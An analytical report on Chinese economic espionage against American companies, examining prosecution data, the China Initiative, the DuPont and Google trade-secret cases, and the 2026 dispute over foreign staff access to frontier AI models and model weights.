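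Of the 276 people who spied for China in Nowrasteh's data, 171 were born there, 65 were native-born Americans and 20 were born in Taiwan. Keeping out everyone born in China would have left 105 spies. That figure may be too low, because he assumed that foreign-born people were spying for their home country unless the evidence pointed elsewhere.

### Did cases rise with the number of people?

Nowrasteh found 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019, an increase from about one a year to about ten. The number of Chinese students and workers in the United States also rose steeply over the same period, so the long-term trend fits the headcount hypothesis reasonably well.

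The 2010s fit the headcount explanation much less well. The Institute of International Education counted roughly 130,000 Chinese students in the United States in 2009–10 and 370,000 in 2019–20. Over the same decade, the number of Chinese-born people whom Nowrasteh found in cases of economic espionage, trade-secret theft and conspiracy to steal trade secrets stayed roughly constant. Some increase in cases may have come later, because most students have no access to company secrets until they stay to work, if they do. But if cases simply followed headcount, they should have risen at least somewhat within ten years as the number of students nearly tripled.

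A steady number of cases suggests that something other than the number of people was limiting it. The limit could have been the capacity of Chinese intelligence, or just as easily that of American investigators and prosecutors. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that more than 2,000 of its investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, and that it opened a new one about every 12 hours, or some 730 a year, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Prosecutors charge only a handful of people with trade-secret theft each year. Many of the FBI's investigations concern hacking or end without enough evidence, but the gap between investigations and charges is so wide that a small change in prosecutors' priorities could double the number of prosecutions.

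Relations between the US and Chinese governments also matter. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) lists 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Reported incidents fell sharply after Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 to restrict commercial espionage by government bodies, then recovered within a year. The number of Chinese people in America did not follow the same pattern. However, 46% of the incidents involved hacking, which a government can order its staff to stop. Such an agreement may not influence an engineer who hopes to start a company in Shanghai.

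### Prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act

Until 1996, an American company whose trade secrets were stolen usually had to sue the thief. That year Congress, then worried mainly about France, passed the Economic Espionage Act, which made the theft a federal crime and created two offences. Economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents, while theft of trade secrets requires no foreign connection.

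Several researchers have used the Act's court records to examine who faces charges and what happens to them.

| Study | Sample | Share of Chinese defendants | Cases that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's first study | 136 cases, 187 defendants, 1997–2015 | 17% before 2009, 52% afterwards | |
| Kim's second study | 190 cases, 276 defendants, 1996–2020 | 38% | 25% for Chinese defendants, 11% for Western ones |
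| Fang and Li | 253 cases, 419 defendants, 1996–2021 | About 40% | 30% for Chinese defendants, 18% for all others |

The lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim wrote the first study, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2017). He produced the second, *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. The third is *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021). All three used defendants' names to identify their ethnicity, but they define failure differently. Kim also counted people convicted only of false statements or similar offences that arose from the investigation itself, while Fang and Li counted only dismissals and acquittals.

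The Chinese share of defendants tripled around 2009, while Asian Americans' share of the population rose only from 4.1% in 2000 to 5.6% in 2010. Kim attributes the jump to a shift in the Justice Department's attention towards China, but accepts that this may reflect growing dealings between the United States and China. China was also becoming a better place to sell stolen technology. The data cannot separate these explanations, since each would produce more Chinese defendants at about the same time.

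Kim claims that as many as one in three Asian Americans charged under the Act may have been falsely accused. Of the Asian American defendants whose cases had finished, 27% were not convicted of anything and another 6% were convicted only of false statements. One in three is an upper limit because, as Kim points out, a failed prosecution does not prove innocence. Prosecutors may drop a case after a judge excludes important evidence, or to avoid revealing secrets in court.

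Even if every defendant in a failed case was innocent, that would explain little of the difference in spying rates. Removing 25% of Chinese defendants and 11% of Western ones would lower the ratio between the two groups by only about 16%, and most of the people in Nowrasteh's data had been convicted. Selective investigation could matter much more. If adjusting for access reduces the Chinese-born ratio to about eight, investigators would have to be eight times as likely to catch a Chinese-born thief as a native-born one to account for the rest. That gap seems too large for selective investigation to be the whole explanation, but part of the difference could easily come from the FBI looking harder at people with ties to China.

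The bias from relying on press releases is easier to measure. Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases about 83% of defendants with Chinese names but only 51% of those with Western names. A researcher who used only press releases would therefore count about 1.6 defendants with Chinese names for every one with a Western name, even if the true numbers were equal. Nowrasteh also used lists from court records, so the effect on his data should be smaller.

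### Foreign nationals or people of Chinese descent?

CSIS concludes that nationality, not ethnicity, predicts espionage. Mulvenon reaches the same conclusion in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, a chapter that also criticizes the methods of Kim's first study. Nowrasteh's figures support the conclusion about ethnicity. Native-born Americans of Chinese descent accounted for only five of the spies in his data, or 0.9% of native-born spies, slightly less than their 1.1% share of the population.

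The part about nationality needs more care, because many people born in China have become American citizens. Kim classed 51% of defendants of Chinese descent as citizens, but he presumed citizenship unless a document identified the defendant as foreign. Fang and Li searched more court papers and found that 36% of defendants with Chinese names were citizens. On either figure, a company that excluded only foreign nationals would have missed at least a third of these defendants. It would also have missed all eight people on Xu Yanjun's list for background checks.

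### Testing prosecutors for prejudice

Fang and Li asked whether prosecutors were prejudiced or responding to more crime. If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, their weakest cases should fail equally often for every group. A higher failure rate for one group suggests that they charge its members on weaker evidence.

But researchers can see only the average failure rate, which may differ between groups even when prosecutors apply the same standard, because one group may include more people caught with overwhelming evidence. Fang and Li dealt with this partly through a model in which potential thieves and prosecutors respond to each other. A conviction is worth 1 to a prosecutor, and charging someone from group r subtracts t_r from that payoff, where t_r is lower if the prosecutor is prejudiced against the group. When prosecutors ignore one type of person, more people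 of that type steal, until charging them becomes worthwhile. In equilibrium, the conviction rate for every type within a group is t_r, so the average case and the weakest case have the same chance of success. A lower conviction rate for Chinese defendants would then indicate prejudice.

This model relies on a strong assumption, that thieves know how likely prosecutors are to charge people like them. Fang and Li therefore also looked at cases that were arguably borderline, such as those in which one defendant was found guilty and another went free. In these cases, Chinese defendants were still about 12 percentage points more likely to have their charges dismissed or be acquitted.

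The timing also suggests that enforcement changed. The gap in dismissals was not statistically significant before 2012 and was 16.5 points afterwards. In 2013 President Obama promised that the Justice Department would do more about Chinese espionage. But the later gap is only weakly significant, so the evidence that it widened is suggestive at best.

Citizenship seems to have given Chinese Americans little protection. Charges against them failed about 13 percentage points more often than charges against other citizens, and about as often as charges against Chinese nationals. This weakens one innocent explanation for the higher failure rate, that prosecutors rushed to charge foreigners before they could leave the country.

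It is harder to rule out an effect of the China connection itself. Among defendants accused of helping China, 137 had Chinese names and only 17 had Western names, so the effect of having a Chinese name is difficult to separate from the effect of being in a case about China. Such cases may depend on witnesses and documents that American prosecutors cannot reach. Prosecutors may also value a conviction for helping China more, and accept a lower chance of winning, whatever the defendant's ethnicity.

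Fugitives complicate the comparison further. Fang and Li's failure rates cover only closed cases, so they exclude 33 fugitive defendants, 24 of whom were Chinese. If all the fugitives had returned and been convicted, the failure rate would have been about 24% for Chinese defendants and 17% for the others, a much smaller gap. But fleeing does not prove guilt. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China after her indictment in 2008. She returned in 2013, after South Korean border officials detained her, and a jury acquitted her of every charge.

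### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative, its first national security programme aimed at a single country, in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. According to *The China Initiative Wasn’t Racist* in The American Conservative, Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, justified the initiative by noting that the department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016. Yet people born in China appeared in trade-secret cases throughout those years. Sessions was evidently using a narrower definition of spying, which made it easy to show a sudden increase from zero.

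The programme soon moved well beyond spying. Nowrasteh counted 30 people on American soil among its prosecutions up to 2019. Of those 30, 21 were born in China, and only 12 were charged with economic espionage, trade-secret theft or conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Some of these prosecutions had begun before the programme existed. Prosecutors also went after academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding or appointments on grant applications. Rowe, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, found that almost all the professors had been convicted of some crime but none had been charged with economic espionage. Universities were an unlikely place to find stolen secrets, since academics publish most of what they discover, and only 3% of the cases in Kim's second study involved theft from academic or government research institutions.

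In *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese*, Yu (2024) puts the total number of individual defendants at 148. Kao and Tadepalli report that 88% of the defendants in MIT Technology Review's own 2021 database of the programme's cases were of Chinese heritage. That figure is weak evidence of how often Chinese scientists steal secrets, because a programme that looks for undisclosed ties to China will mostly find people with ties to China, and failing to disclose a grant is not theft.

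The best-known failure was the case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese connections in research grant applications. A court dismissed all the charges in January 2022. The Justice Department ended the programme the following month and replaced it with one that covered several countries, although China remained a priority.

### Thefts that never reach court

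In one of the most recent counts, Kao and Tadepalli found 164 attempts at economic espionage against American companies up to 2024 and attributed 129 of them (79%) to China. That share is much higher than the 46% of defendants in Kim's second study whose alleged thefts benefited China, mainly because Kim included thefts for American competitors. Kao and Tadepalli also included hacking and incidents that were never prosecuted, which they found in news articles, company statements and reports by security firms. They could not count thefts that went unnoticed or that companies kept quiet about.

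The thief delivered the information in 126 of the 164 attempts. Kao and Tadepalli compared the victims with other companies in the same industry and found that the victims' revenue fell by about 40% within five years. Companies that stopped the theft in time suffered no comparable loss. The estimate may be too high for a typical theft, because the cases that become public tend to be serious. It may also partly reflect poor management, if badly run companies are worse at stopping thieves and would have declined anyway.

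Visa records show that the victims hired as many Chinese graduates with advanced science and engineering degrees after the theft as before, though the headcount hypothesis implies that hiring fewer would have lowered their risk. They may have decided that these employees were worth the risk, or relied on better security. Some may also have feared discrimination lawsuits, in which case their hiring is weak evidence of how risky they thought foreign staff were.

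Recent totals often mix different offences. The Bradford Era's *House report* (2025) describes a congressional count of more than 60 cases in 20 states connected with the Chinese Communist Party, but that count includes the harassment of dissidents. The headline also refers to 224 espionage incidents in three years, which is probably a mistake, since 224 is CSIS's total since 2000.

Enforcement seems to have intensified again in 2026. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that immigration lawyers and activists saw increased targeting of Chinese researchers. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) reports that former federal prosecutor Robert Fisher said in June that most of the investigations had not yet led to charges. Lawyers who defend researchers see only the people under suspicion, so they cannot tell whether espionage itself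 has increased.

On 1 December a grand jury indicted a Chinese citizen on charges of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making false statements, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026). Border officers had encountered the defendant at Detroit's airport in September. If many of the current investigations end in similar charges, the number of Chinese defendants could rise sharply without any additional theft by insiders.

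## Thefts for Chinese companies: DuPont's pigment and Google's AI chips

Many of the thieves in the prosecution records had no known handler. Two cases from federal courts in northern California show how such people found buyers. Walter Liew, a California businessman, sold DuPont's method for making white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied files about AI chips while looking for a job, and later for investors, in China.

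### DuPont's white pigment

Titanium dioxide whitens paint, plastics and paper. DuPont led the industry in making it by the chloride route, which Chinese companies had failed to develop efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Liew met Chinese officials in the 1990s and learned that China had made this process a priority. The main attraction was commercial, although the process also yields a chemical with military and aerospace uses. Spybusters' *Stealing White* (2016) quotes John Carlin, then head of the department's national security division, as saying the theft was about "something you can make a buck off of".

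Liew was born in Malaysia to Chinese parents and had become an American citizen, according to The Washington Times (2014). He hired retired DuPont engineers for their knowledge of the company's process. The most important was Robert Maegerle, who had worked for DuPont from 1956 to 1991, according to 415 Group's *First jury conviction under Economic Espionage Act*. Another former engineer, Tze Chao, pleaded guilty in 2012 to conspiracy to commit economic espionage. A third killed himself that year on the day he was due to sign a plea agreement. The FBI said Liew and his wife paid retired engineers thousands of dollars for documents, according to Washington Examiner's *California man sentenced to 15 years for espionage*. Liew's contracts with the Pangang companies were worth about $28 million between 1998 and 2011.

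Liew did much of what a handler does, finding people with the right knowledge, paying them and passing on what they supplied. Chinese officials only had to tell him what the country wanted, and Pangang had to pay for it. No intelligence officer appears in the published accounts of the case, although prosecutors would have had good reason to mention one.

Maegerle had left DuPont seven years before the first of those contracts, so by then DuPont could not have stopped him by changing whom it employed or who could open its files. The scheme came to light only in August 2010, when an anonymous writer told DuPont that Liew and others had sold its technology to China, according to JD Supra.

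In 2014 a jury convicted Liew of economic espionage and Maegerle of trade-secret offences and obstruction of justice. Liew received 15 years in prison. In 2017 an appeals court overturned part of the verdict and ordered that Liew be resentenced, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*.

Prosecutors had much less success against the buyer. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, they charged Pangang Group and three subsidiaries in 2012, their first use of the Economic Espionage Act against a company owned by the Chinese government. For years the defendants argued that prosecutors had not properly delivered the summonses, and the trial court repeatedly agreed. The companies then claimed the immunity of a foreign state, and lost on appeal in 2021 and 2025. The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days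 later the Justice Department dropped the case without giving a reason, and it cannot bring the same charges again.

The dismissal does not undo Liew's conviction or establish that Pangang was innocent. Sidley, a law firm, suggests that conduct that happened so long ago and so far away was hard to prove. Another state-owned company, the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua, was acquitted of economic espionage, according to the Daily Journal. Court records are therefore a much better guide to the people who sell secrets in America than to the companies in China that want them.

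### What Ding took from Google

Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to California at 23, earned a master's degree and worked for two chip-design companies before joining Google in 2019. He developed software for the data centres where Google trains AI models, so he had authorised access to confidential files about their chips.

The Wire China traces Ding's search for other work. In August 2020 he began exchanging messages with Julian Li, a recruiter in China, who later introduced him to six companies. None of these introductions led to much, and one company thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. In April 2022 Li arranged a call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Ding took the call in May and uploaded his first batch of Google files on 21 May. Rongshu offered him the job in June for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800.

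Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A Google security employee testified that this removed details the company's monitoring software relied on, such as the authors' names and the original folder. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, more than 2,000 of which contained trade secrets. The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, a networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but did not include a trained AI model.

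Ding left Rongshu in April 2023, after several investors had turned the two men down, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that advises new companies and invests in them, normally $300,000 for a 7% stake. Prosecutors said that he sent MiraclePlus a video presenting Google's technology as his own, and that he set up a false email account in the name of a Google vice-president to use as a reference. MiraclePlus accepted him, and in November 2023 he stood on a stage in Beijing beside a slide that described Google's computing platform and a plan to "replicate and upgrade it".

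### Nineteen months without an alarm

Google nearly caught Ding three weeks before it did. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files, and this time its security staff noticed. Ding, who was in China, told an investigator by video that he had no plans to leave Google, and signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads. Ding had left his badge with an intern, who scanned it at the office. Google had a system for spotting employees whose badge and laptop were in different places, but it failed to flag him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024).

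At the end of December, somebody outside Google told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Investigators searched the company's records and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google's software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, so the company had the evidence but did not recognise it. It learned of the theft because Ding advertised his knowledge of its systems to investors. A thief who kept quiet might well have left the country undetected, which is another reason to treat known cases as a poor sample of all thefts.

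### From 14 convictions to seven

On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called these the first convictions for economic espionage related to AI. They stood for less than seven months, but many pages written before August still report them as the outcome.

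The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the government had organised the theft, so the lack of a handler was not enough to clear Ding. Judge Vince Chhabria had rejected that defence before the trial, Courthouse News reported.

Ding had discussed business with state-owned companies in autumn 2023, but the thefts that prosecutors had put to the jury ended that spring. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury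 as a theft.

On 20 August 2026, Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. Chhabria wrote that, at most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023 (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

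On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions restored (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft.

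Ding's sentence was far shorter than Liew's partly because the harm was much less certain. Liew sold a working process for millions of dollars. Prosecutors produced no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secret files to anyone, or even opened them after the upload. A defence expert thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the files. Ding had still given himself the means to help a competitor, and Google had no way to get the knowledge back.

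A handler might have made Ding more dangerous. Xu Yanjun sent the GE Aviation engineer a list of what he wanted. Nobody is known to have given Ding such instructions, and he held the files for months while trying to raise money.

### Recruiters, investors and talent programmes

Ding went through something like a recruitment cycle without an intelligence officer. A commercial recruiter found him, several companies assessed him, and Rongshu offered him a salary. None of them needed to belong to an intelligence service or know about the uploads. A commercial recruiter can also work openly and approach as many engineers as time allows, without the precautions that slow secret meetings.

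Chinese talent programmes could do the same job for the state. They offer salaries, research money and laboratory space to people who bring expertise from abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, these offers encourage researchers to transfer knowledge to China. Applicants identify themselves and describe what they can contribute, so officials don't have to search for them. Most of that knowledge may be legal to share, since engineers can take general skills to a new job, though not their employer's documents.

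Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai around early December 2023, more than 18 months after his first upload, and promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. He had applied to MiraclePlus earlier, but that was also after the main uploads had ended. Offers made in response to these applications could not have prompted those uploads.

| Date | Ding's dealings in China | What he did with Google's files |
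|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Call with Rongshu's chairman | First uploads |
| June 2022 | Job offer from Rongshu | More uploads, continuing into spring 2023 |
| 30 May 2023 | Application to MiraclePlus | Main uploads already over |
| Early December 2023 | Application to the talent programme | Downloaded the stolen files to his own computer later that month |

The prospect of a job at Rongshu best fits when the theft began. The talent programme may have given him a reason to keep the files, but it probably did not prompt him to take them unless he had planned to apply all along.

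Other cases tie talent programmes to theft more closely. Xiaorong You, a chemist, stole formulas for the coatings inside drink cans to start a company in China. She and her Chinese partner received government grants for it, including an award from the Thousand Talents Plan, the best known of these programmes. A jury convicted her in 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chemist Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*. Chenguang Gong, an engineer with American and Chinese citizenship, had applied to several talent programmes before he took more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company. The files included technology for detecting missile launches. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of theft and received 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

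These cases don't establish that the programmes cause theft. Someone who has already decided to sell an employer's secrets in China will apply for any money on offer there. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare participants with similar engineers who never applied, which they can't do from convictions alone.

The China Initiative's cases over undisclosed Chinese ties are even weaker evidence, since many alleged no theft. In one, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a scientist with NASA funding. According to AIP, the Justice Department argued that such concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, while critics thought the department was prosecuting people for minor administrative mistakes.

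The American government has begun to punish investors too. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the department said that MiraclePlus had given support connected with the theft. China's commerce ministry objected, and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The prosecutors in Ding's case had argued that he deceived MiraclePlus, so its investment is poor evidence that it set out to buy stolen technology. But he openly proposed to copy Google's platform, which should have made any investor ask where the details would come from.

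### Nationality or opportunity?

The capacity hypothesis does not cover thieves who find their own buyers, as volunteer spies do. The headcount hypothesis fits them only partly, because they can be citizens or former employees as well as foreign nationals.

Suppose 400 foreign nationals and 600 citizens have access to a company's secrets. Each year 0.2% of the foreign nationals and 0.1% of the citizens steal something to sell abroad, so the company should expect 1.4 thefts a year. Replacing half the foreign nationals with citizens would reduce that to 1.2, a fall of about 14%. If a boom in the foreign industry doubled the value of stolen secrets, and both theft rates doubled as a result, the original staff would commit 2.8 thefts a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how a change in the market could outweigh a large change in hiring.

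Nationality still affects who can take advantage of an opportunity. Ding negotiated in Chinese, had contacts in the industry and planned to live in Shanghai. Few American-born engineers could have done the same. But a broker can make up for a lack of such ties, as Liew did for Maegerle, who needed only to know the process. The two cases support commercial opportunity as the main explanation, with ties to China making the opportunity easier to use. They give little support to the strict headcount hypothesis, because a count of foreign nationals would have included Ding but not Liew.

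A thief need not come from the buyer's country either, so a check for employees of that nationality can miss him. Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight hacking tools from an American defence contractor between 2022 and 2025. The buyer was a Russian broker that openly advertised for such tools and had the Russian government as a customer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026).

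AI companies also accuse staff of taking secrets to domestic rivals. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files after accepting a job offer from OpenAI. This is only xAI's account, but the alleged motive, a better job at a competitor, involves no foreign state. An American company can sue an American rival in American courts, whereas prosecutors needed years just to serve Pangang with a summons. Thefts for domestic competitors are therefore more likely to end in civil lawsuits, which counts of criminal prosecutions leave out.

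## Frontier model weights and the 2026 dispute over foreign staff

Linwei Ding took files about Google's AI chips but no model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. Anyone who copies a model's weights and has enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. In June 2026 the American government briefly barred foreign nationals, including some of the developer's own staff, from two of the most advanced, or "frontier", models.

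### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer.

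Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The dispute was about what people could do with the models, and neither side accused an employee of spying. People who can query a model usually cannot copy its weights, so barring foreign staff from using it goes much further than preventing weight theft requires.

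The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of "certain trusted partners", but only for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) had published a letter from Congress questioning the new use of export controls, and a customer with employees in Canada had sued. Mayer Brown considers a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country, unprecedented.

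The effect on staff may have been intended. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Companies objected, and President Trump's executive order on AI in early June did not include the proposal. This is a second-hand account of private discussions, but it would explain why the companies took the Anthropic letter as a warning about their own staff.

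The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump had signed a week before the letter, took a different approach. It required the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, or by 3 October. The help on offer includes threat intelligence, joint security exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting". The vetting provision does not mention nationality, and companies can decline the help.

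Officials and experts have since paid more attention to spying on AI companies but have not settled who may work there. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). By mid-October, the government had still not published its voluntary framework for releasing frontier models (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that the June controls had in effect turned this framework into a licensing system. A November rule covers foreign customers who use advanced chips remotely, which is a separate problem from foreign employees (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*).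 On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still arguing in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should take responsibility for the companies' security.

The dispute over foreign staff intensified sharply after the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, in October on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations (Justice Department 2026, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*). Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room he was not authorized to enter (Kanchwala 2026, *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*). The FBI says that he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia (Gioino 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). OpenAI dismissed him and reported no sign of customer data theft (Pandey 2026,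 *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found*).

Alfozan is presumed innocent, and prosecutors can prove the charge without showing that any government was involved. Whether a ban on foreign staff would have covered him depends on how it defined a foreigner. He had a green card, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). American export rules do not normally count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban that used the same definition would not have applied to him.

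### How many AI researchers are foreign?

Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a count by the research group MacroPolo, which found that 38% of people who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

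Neither figure measures the share of foreign nationals, because some researchers who were born or educated in China have become American citizens, and some Americans studied abroad. Most people who publish at conferences have no access to a frontier company's weights. The companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so an outsider cannot say how many foreign nationals could copy a model. The figures do suggest that a company that refused to hire anyone born or educated abroad would turn away most of the leading researchers in the country.

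### The case for exclusion

Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee argued for excluding Chinese nationals in June 2026, though they were writing about the government's national laboratories. IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026) reports that they cited more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year and called the numbers "a systemic exposure". They also cited China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese citizens to support state intelligence work.

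Like earlier counts of Chinese students, the number of visits does not show how many people could reach anything secret. The argument is stronger for the few people who can copy model weights. A company cannot get stolen weights back, so it might reasonably give up a lot to prevent an unlikely theft. Nationality is also quick to check, and an employee who passes careful vetting can still come under pressure years later. American prosecution records suggest a higher rate of spying among people born in China, although differences in access and in the FBI's attention account for an unknown part of the gap.

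China's intelligence law adds less to this case than it seems to. We cannot infer from a formal duty how many Chinese engineers abroad would obey it. China also does not recognise dual nationality, so the law's duty on citizens no longer formally binds an engineer who becomes an American. But if the engineer's parents still live in Nanjing, an officer there can offer to help them or threaten them. Excluding foreign nationals therefore removes the people the law covers but leaves others whom China could influence.

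Dwoskin and colleagues report that in April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, who holds a senior national security post at OpenAI, proposed letting foreign AI workers become citizens faster. This might help keep talented people in America. It would also reduce the number of foreign nationals at AI companies, but the new citizens would have the same relatives, travel and friendships as before.

### The case for judging contacts and conduct

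Just Security proposes that companies look at what employees do and whom they deal with. American arms-export rules already allow something similar. Under those rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from seeing technical data, and some employers can instead screen staff for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties.

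How closely employees are checked would depend on what they could access. Most would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared against government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would have a fuller review of their foreign contacts. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would be checked continuously against criteria borrowed from government security clearances, such as debt and foreign influence.

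This approach would cover some people whom a nationality rule misses, such as the naturalised engineers on Xu Yanjun's list. But almost anyone who phones a parent in China has "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals, and a reviewer who treated every such call as a danger would exclude nearly all Chinese-born staff. Vetting also misses people who have few suspicious ties or hide them well. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, for example, both held security clearances.

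California law is another obstacle because an employer that pays an outside firm for a detailed background report must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but an employee whom the government mistook for someone else might never learn why they lost the job.

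This system would still treat nationalities differently. Existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, who need individual licences. For military technical data, the government's policy is to refuse those licences. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep some employees out of certain weapons-related tests but let them use the models for other work.

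### How weights differ from earlier secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares weights with the know-how that goes into building a model. Anyone who has the weights can use the model immediately, without further research, whereas the Soviet Union needed reactors and factories before it could use a stolen bomb design. A spy may therefore need to copy the weights only once.

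A stolen copy loses value as developers release better models. A foreign service that wanted each new model would need an agent who stayed in place for years, as the KGB did because naval codes kept changing. The capacity hypothesis would then matter more. But if a model could help someone build a weapon or break into important computer systems, a single copy could do great harm even after better models appeared.

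Weights are in some ways easier to protect than older secrets. A physicist at Los Alamos could not design part of the bomb without learning something about it, but many researchers can study a model without being able to copy its weights. A company can keep the weights on a small number of guarded servers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build on, recommended doing this and giving fewer people access. Because the weights are a large file, moving them out of a data centre takes longer and is easier to notice than photographing a page.

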